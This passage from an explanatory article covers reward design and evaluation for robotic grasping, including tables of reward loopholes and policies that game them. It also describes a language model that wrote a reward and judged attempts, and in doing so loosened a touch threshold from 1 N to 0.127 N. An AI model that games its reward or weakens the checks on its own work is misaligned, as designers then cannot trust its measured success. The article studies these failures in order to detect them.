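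If the goal position is on the table, pushing may be the quickest and safest solution. Adding a grasp check to the success condition would force the robot to grip an object it could slide. In cluttered scenes, *Hierarchical Visual Policy Learning* gives a reward of 0.75 for a push that lowers at least one object and 1 for a successful pick-and-place.

#### When a disliked behaviour solves the task

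If a parcel only has to reach a bin undamaged, scooping it meets the requirements, and a reward that requires a pinch could make the robot slower or less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that a designer's idea of good behaviour can be a poor guide. Abuelsamen's survey describes a reward function from Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward. Its values correlated at −0.26 with those of a human-written reward, yet it scored 1.45 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1. Another method in the survey learned finger movements by reinforcement learning, and it performed worse when the designers also rewarded it for matching human fingertips.

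Designers often leave important requirements unstated. For example, after lifting a parcel, the robot may have to carry it around a corner or turn it, which a loose hold may not allow.

Before adding a condition, a designer can ask which requirement the behaviour violates. The gripper that Iqbal and colleagues trained violated a clear one, because a real gripper cannot snap around a rigid object. If the only objection to a scoop is that it doesn't look like a grasp, the success condition should probably allow it.

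### Conditions and their loopholes

In the table, "reported" means that researchers observed the behaviour or a close equivalent in another task. The other loopholes follow from the formulas.

| Condition | What it blocks | What still passes | Usual counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp bonus at every step | little by itself | gripping without lifting | one-time bonus; larger success payment |
| Contact on both pads | pushing with one finger | pressing on the top | force-direction test |
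| Minimum contact force | light touches | fingers sunk into the object (reported) | limits on force and overlap |
| Height only during a grasp | reward for height in flight | tipping a gripped object; throwing to an ungated success test | no table contact; grasp check at success |
| "Has touched" flag | height before first contact | throwing or scooping after one contact | reset rule; hold time |
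| Object-speed penalty | most profitable tosses | avoiding the object (reported) | contact reward; no penalty at low speed |
| Hold time or stillness | objects in free flight | resting or entangled objects | push test; overlap limit |
| Scripted lift | throws by the policy | scooping; snapping around the object (reported) | contact test; fingertip-force penalty |

### Does the patching ever end?

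On one view, adding conditions never removes every loophole, because every test measures something slightly different from holding, and training searches for cases where the two differ. The gripper that snapped around objects passed a lift test that looks close to the definition of a grasp. Abuelsamen argues that a quantity the policy optimises cannot also be used to evaluate that policy, because the policy learns the measure instead of the property it stands for.

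The opposing view is that a few physical conditions are enough for rigid objects. If only the hand touches the object and the object stays still relative to the hand for longer than a toss could last, the hand must be supporting it. If the object also stays in place when pushed from several directions, the grip can bear those loads. A hook or a deep scoop might pass these tests, but it would also carry the object safely. The designer would still have to choose the loads and the hold time, but wouldn't need a new rule for every kind of throw.

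The second view seems right for rigid objects in an accurate simulation. The snapping gripper doesn't refute it, because the trick worked only where the simulated objects didn't behave like rigid ones. Adding one penalty was apparently enough to produce policies that sometimes worked on a real arm, although a single case can't show how often one fix is enough. The case does suggest that once the tests for holding are sound, the designer should look for further exploits in the contact physics.

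Physical tests still need to be combined with dense rewards, because an untrained agent would almost never pass the tests. These rewards for reaching and grasping are proxies, and the agent may collect them without finishing the task. The designer can make this a worse strategy than finishing by keeping them small compared with the reward for passing the tests. The tests are also harder to define for soft objects. A hand can hold one corner of a cloth firmly while the rest lies on the table, so the designer has to decide how much of the cloth must leave the table before it counts as lifted.

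## How can a designer tell whether a patched reward works?

After adding a grasp check or a speed penalty, a designer can check whether the robot now lifts objects properly by running a separate success test over many episodes and watching recordings of how the robot passed or failed. These give better evidence than the reward that the training code already logs, because a designer can tell little from the reward about how the robot earned it.

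### Why a rising reward proves little

An agent's return can rise without more successful lifts, because the reward includes terms for partial progress. In PickCube, with the goal 20 cm above the cube, an arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table earns 2.24 per step, or 112 over a 50-step episode. An arm that only hovers beside the cube earns about 50, and one that brings the cube to the goal by step 20 earns about 190. A mean return of 112 could come from an arm that never lifts the cube, or from one that succeeds in 44% of episodes and hovers in the rest.

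A patch also changes the scale of the reward. If the old reward gave 300 per episode for scooping and the new one gives 200 for a firm grip, the logged reward falls even though the behaviour has improved. The designer has to score both policies with the same test to compare them.

A designer who checks only the reward can miss a failure, as happened in the bottle project that Classmethod logged in August 2026. The run described earlier, in which the hand pushed the bottle or knocked it over, trained 128 simulated robots in parallel for 300 iterations. It ended with a mean reward of about +0.91 but no successful lifts, and by then about 13% of attempts left the bottle outside the workspace.

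### A success test separate from the reward

The success test should stay the same while the designer changes the reward, and it should measure something the reward doesn't. If both use the same grasp check, a pose that passes the check without a real grasp earns the reward and passes the test. Testing the grasp with a scripted lift or a push on the held object avoids this.

A designer can do some of the checking before training by scripting motions that exploit known loopholes, such as tossing the cube or pressing on its top, and adding up the reward for each. If one of these motions gets nearly as much reward as a proper lift, the reward function needs another change. This only covers loopholes the designer has thought of, so the trained policy still needs testing.

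Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, use a demanding test for picking up household objects with a simulated Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. An attempt succeeds only if all of these conditions hold at the same time step:

- The grasp check passes for the target object.
- The hand is within 5 cm of its rest position.
- Every arm joint is within 0.6 radians of its rest angle.
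- The arm and base are almost still.
- The robot's collision forces, added up over the episode, total no more than 5,000 N.

To pass the test, the robot has to carry the object to the hand's rest position and still be holding it when the arm stops, so a throw fails. The test has no height threshold.

### Sorting episodes by what happened

A success rate doesn't show why the other attempts failed. Shukla and colleagues therefore have the simulator record five kinds of event, in the order they occur:

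| Event | When the code records it |
|---|---|
| Contact | the force between hand and object rises from zero |
| Grasped | the grasp check changes from fail to pass |
| Dropped | the grasp check changes from pass to fail |
| Success | the full success test starts to pass |
| Excessive collisions | the total collision force exceeds 5,000 N |

A set of rules then assigns each attempt to one of nine types. For example, an attempt with only contact, grasped and success, in that order, is a straightforward success. The next table shows the share of each type in a house-tidying task, with one column for policies trained on a single object each and another for one policy trained on all nine objects.

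| Type of attempt | One policy per object | One policy for all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward success | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| Success after a drop on the way | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Success, then a drop | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Success, then excessive collisions | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| Failure through excessive collisions | 12.4% | 19.7% |
| Failure to reach the object | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Contact but no grasp | 1.2% | 3.2% |
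| Grasp, then a drop | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Grasp, but too slow to finish | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Collisions account for about two-thirds of the failures in both columns. With one policy per object, failed grasps and drops together make up only 1.5 of the 18.3 percentage points lost. This figure may understate how much a better grasp reward could help, because the rules count any failed attempt that exceeds the collision limit as a collision failure, even if the robot also failed to grasp the object.

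The labels were more informative for a box of crackers, which the gripper can hold only across its shortest side. The policy trained on all nine objects picked up the box in 29% of attempts and touched it but couldn't grasp it in another 28%. A policy trained only on the box picked it up in 72% of attempts, and failed grasps fell to 2.5%. This suggests that the shared policy had not learned to handle the box's shape.

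#### Success at any step or at the end

The labels also show why two ways of counting success can give different results. In one task, the robot had to pick up an apple in apartments it had not seen in training. A policy trained on both an apple and a bowl met the success condition at some point in 67% of attempts, but at the end in only 26%. Nearly all of the difference came from collisions after the pick-up, and the robot hardly ever dropped the apple.

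The figure that matters depends on what the robot does next. In the longer tasks, the next skill takes over as soon as the pick-up succeeds, so later collisions by the first policy would never happen. If the robot has to keep holding the object, the figure at the end matters.

#### When a drop counts as placing

The test for putting an object down checks that it is within 15 cm of the goal, but not how it got there. In the tidying task, the policies trained on single objects released the object inside this region in 27% of attempts. In another 25%, they let go outside it and the object dropped in. Nearly half of these successes were drops, which could break a real cup.

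Shukla and colleagues then trained new policies to imitate selected recordings of a related task, in which the robot puts away groceries. A policy that imitated only careful placements placed objects about three times as often as it dropped them, while one that imitated only drops dropped objects about twice as often as it placed them. Their success rates were similar, at 46% and 49%, so a designer could not have told from the success rate alone which policy was careful.

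#### Events to add for a lift reward

These labels wouldn't identify a throw. If the hand bats the object across the room, the label is the same as for a gentle touch without a grasp. "Dropped" likewise covers both a slip and a deliberate throw. A designer who is testing a lift reward could add three events:

- The object leaves the table while the grasp check fails.
- The object moves faster than a set speed relative to the hand.
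- The raised object touches something other than the hand.

The labels also depend on the simulator's grasp check, so they share its false positives.

### Testing over many episodes

During training, a policy usually adds random variation to its actions so that it can discover better ones. To test the finished policy fairly, the designer switches this variation off, which is called deterministic evaluation. In the Classmethod project, for example, a separate policy for moving the hand towards the bottle without disturbing it succeeded in 55% to 63% of attempts late in training, but in all 768 test episodes without the variation.

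The grasping policy passed 766 of 768 episodes, and the other two ran out of time. The bottle weighed 0.62 kg, about as much as a full 600 ml drink, after its mass increased in five stages from 0.08 kg during training. It always started in the same place in this test but in varying positions in the run that reached +0.91, so the two results are not a before-and-after comparison.

The bottle's position, shape and mass never changed, so the 768 episodes were nearly repeats of one another. If they had been independent, two failures would put the true failure rate between about 0.03% and 0.9%, with 95% confidence. The result shows that the policy is reliable for that bottle in that position, but it gives little evidence about other situations.

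Classmethod's *Unitree G1 Bottle Grasping and Lifting Reinforcement Learning Project with Isaac Lab* (2026), the final entry in the log, reports broader tests. The combined system for approaching and grasping the bottle passed 748 of 768 episodes (97.4%), and 648 of 768 (84.4%) when the bottle could start anywhere in a larger area.

New surroundings can matter even more. One policy trained by Shukla and colleagues closed a refrigerator in 87% of attempts in familiar apartments but never in new ones, where the door opened against a wall, so the arm couldn't reach the handle.

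#### Choosing among saved policies

Training saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and the last checkpoint isn't always the best. In the bottle project, some earlier checkpoints held the heavy bottle better than later ones, so the developer chose an early one for the final tests.

A designer who picks the checkpoint with the best score needs to measure it again on fresh episodes, because the best score among many is partly luck. Shukla and colleagues tested their policies on 189 episodes after every 100,000 training steps, which gives 500 scores over a run of 50 million steps. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 80%, the highest of 500 such scores would be about 89%. They avoided reporting an inflated score by running 1,000 further episodes for each result.

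#### From simulation to a real bottle

In the final entry, a real G1 robot lifts a full 600 ml bottle off a table. Classmethod gives no success rate for the real robot, so the demonstration shows only that the lift is possible. A person placed the bottle for the robot and took it back afterwards, because the bottle was likely to slip as the arm came down. One of the hand's fingers was broken.

The early attempts show why a success test on a real robot should measure how far the object moves. The program commanded a 2 cm lift, but the bottle barely moved because the arm's joints stopped short of their targets, as they did even with nothing in the hand. A test based on the commanded height would have counted these failed lifts as successes. In the final demonstration, the program commanded a 6 cm lift, but the log doesn't record that the bottle rose that far.

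### Watching recordings

Video can reveal behaviour that no label covers. With the bottle at 0.35 kg, the robot lifted it but tilted it badly. But a single clip can mislead. With the bottle at 0.20 kg, one playback showed a successful lift when only 1% to 3% of training attempts met the success condition.

If 5% of an agent's successes come from a trick, a designer who watches clips of 20 randomly chosen successes has a 64% chance of seeing at least one example, and watching 60 raises the chance to 95%. The designer can find problems faster by also watching the failures with the highest reward, where the reward and the success test conflict most. These would include attempts in which the hand grips the object without lifting it. Successes with unusually low reward are also worth watching, because they may show a good lift that the grasp check misses.

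To catch tricks like the hovering hand, the recordings should show the whole lift, preferably from two directions.

### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a designer has added a grasp condition, a speed penalty and a hold time to the reward, and the robot now lifts properly. To find out which additions were needed, the designer can train three more versions, each with one addition removed. All the versions should get the same amount of training and be judged by the same success test. Each version needs several runs, because two runs with identical settings can end differently. With five runs each, the full reward, the three reduced versions and the original reward take 25 runs.

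If removing a condition changes nothing, another condition may be blocking the same loophole. For example, a grasp condition and a one-second hold time both stop most tosses, so removing either one alone might make no difference. The designer would have to remove both to see their effect. Testing every combination of three conditions takes eight versions of the reward, or 40 runs at five runs per version.

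The same method can test other parts of a system. In the bottle project, a script set the basic finger movements and the policy corrected them. With the corrections switched off, the heavy 0.62 kg bottle never rose more than 4.8 mm and slid about 4 cm sideways, so the learned corrections were necessary for lifting it. This experiment didn't test any reward terms, so it doesn't show which ones made the corrections work.

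### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions, and these need the same checks. In *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, the sparse lifting reward described earlier requires the gripper to touch the object while the object is off the floor. The language model's dense reward instead adds contact and height separately:

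−d + 5C + 2·max(0, z − 0.01) − 10K,

where d is the distance from hand to object and z is the object's height, both in metres. C is 1 during contact, and K is 1 during a collision.

The robot therefore earns the height term while the object is in flight, even without touching it, though the paper reports no robot that exploited this. The gripper in the paper closes automatically on contact, which makes a grasp more likely whenever the hand touches the object.

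Despite the gap, the dense reward was more useful for training than the sparse one. In three of five runs, the robot reached a 100% success rate within 50,000 steps, while no run with the sparse reward learned the task. The researchers also tried adjusting the dense reward's weights during training. The language model ranked recorded attempts, and a program changed the weights until the reward ranked them in a similar order. This way, the robot reached 100% after an average of 19,000 steps.

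The adjustment also fixed a reward for pushing a pair of scissors to a goal. The robot had learned to touch the scissors and stay there, because the reward for being close to them outweighed the reward for pushing. The language model ranked attempts higher when they left the scissors nearer the goal. The next update raised the weight on pushing from 3.2 to 12.7 and lowered the weight on reaching from 9.3 to 2.1.

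However, the method changes only the weights, so it can't make height depend on contact if the formula adds the two separately. The language model also wrote the reward and judged the attempts, so both the reward and the judgments can move away from the intended task in the same way. In a touching task, it counted contacts weaker than 1 N as successes, and the minimum force in the reward then fell from 1 N to 0.127 N. That may be right for a gentle touch, but in a lifting task a similar change could weaken the grasp check while improving the measured agreement. The designer therefore needs a success test that the language model can't change.

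#### A student experiment on reward hacking

A student course project that has not been peer reviewed compared rewards that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt with rewards it refined using training results. The tasks were picking up and placing an object, and sliding one to a target. The students tested each policy on 100 episodes and calculated the correlation between total reward and success. A correlation of 1 means that reward separates successes from failures perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

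| Task | Reward | Success rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | one attempt | 14% | 0.28 |
| Sliding | refined | 64% | 0.87 |
| Sliding | refined, with physical penalties | 62% | 0.82 |
| Pick-and-place | one attempt | 37% | 0.88 |
| Pick-and-place | refined | 52% | 0.96 |
| Pick-and-place | refined, with physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 |

The first sliding reward was the clearest case of a mismatch. It subtracted the object's distance from the target and a small penalty for large actions but gave no bonus for success, so a near miss could earn almost as much as a hit. Refining the reward raised both the success rate and the correlation.

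In the last row, the reward ranks the few successes above the failures almost perfectly, but the robot hardly ever succeeds. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn from a reward. The added penalties, which covered jerky motion, object speed and drops, among other things, may have discouraged the contact needed for a grasp. This fits the earlier concern about speed penalties, but the experiment applied several penalties together, so it can't show which one was responsible for the low success rate.

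The students also tried keeping the policy close to one trained on a sparse reward. This raised pick-and-place success from 52% to 93%, but the share of steps with jerky motion rose from 24% to 58%. A designer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the increase in jerky motion.

### Relying less on hand-made conditions

Some training methods try to reduce the harm from a badly chosen reward term. One of them, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), treats hand-written terms, such as bonuses for reaching and grasping, as hints separate from the reward for the task itself. It trains one policy on the hints alone and a second on the hints and the task reward together. The second policy must earn at least as much task reward as the first. If it earns less, HEPO gives the task reward more weight.

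For lifting, the task reward could be 1 for each step the robot holds the object in the air. Suppose the first policy averages ten such steps per episode and the second only four, because it spends more steps earning the grasp bonus. HEPO would then shift the second policy's training towards holding the object up. But if the first policy never lifts the object, the second can meet the constraint without lifting it. The method also can't correct a task reward that counts a scoop as a grasp.

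DrS, short for Dense reward learning from Stages, replaces the hand-written dense terms with learned ones. The designer divides the task into stages and supplies a yes-or-no test for each, such as whether the robot has grasped the object or whether the object has reached its goal. For each stage, a neural network learns to distinguish attempts that completed it from attempts that didn't. The network's score is the dense reward within that stage, and each completed stage brings a higher reward than the one before. The designer can reuse the learned reward to train a robot on new objects.

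With DrS, the designer no longer has to choose distances and weights for the dense terms, but still has to write the stage tests. If the grasp test passes when both finger pads press on top of a cube, the network will learn to score that pose as progress towards a grasp.
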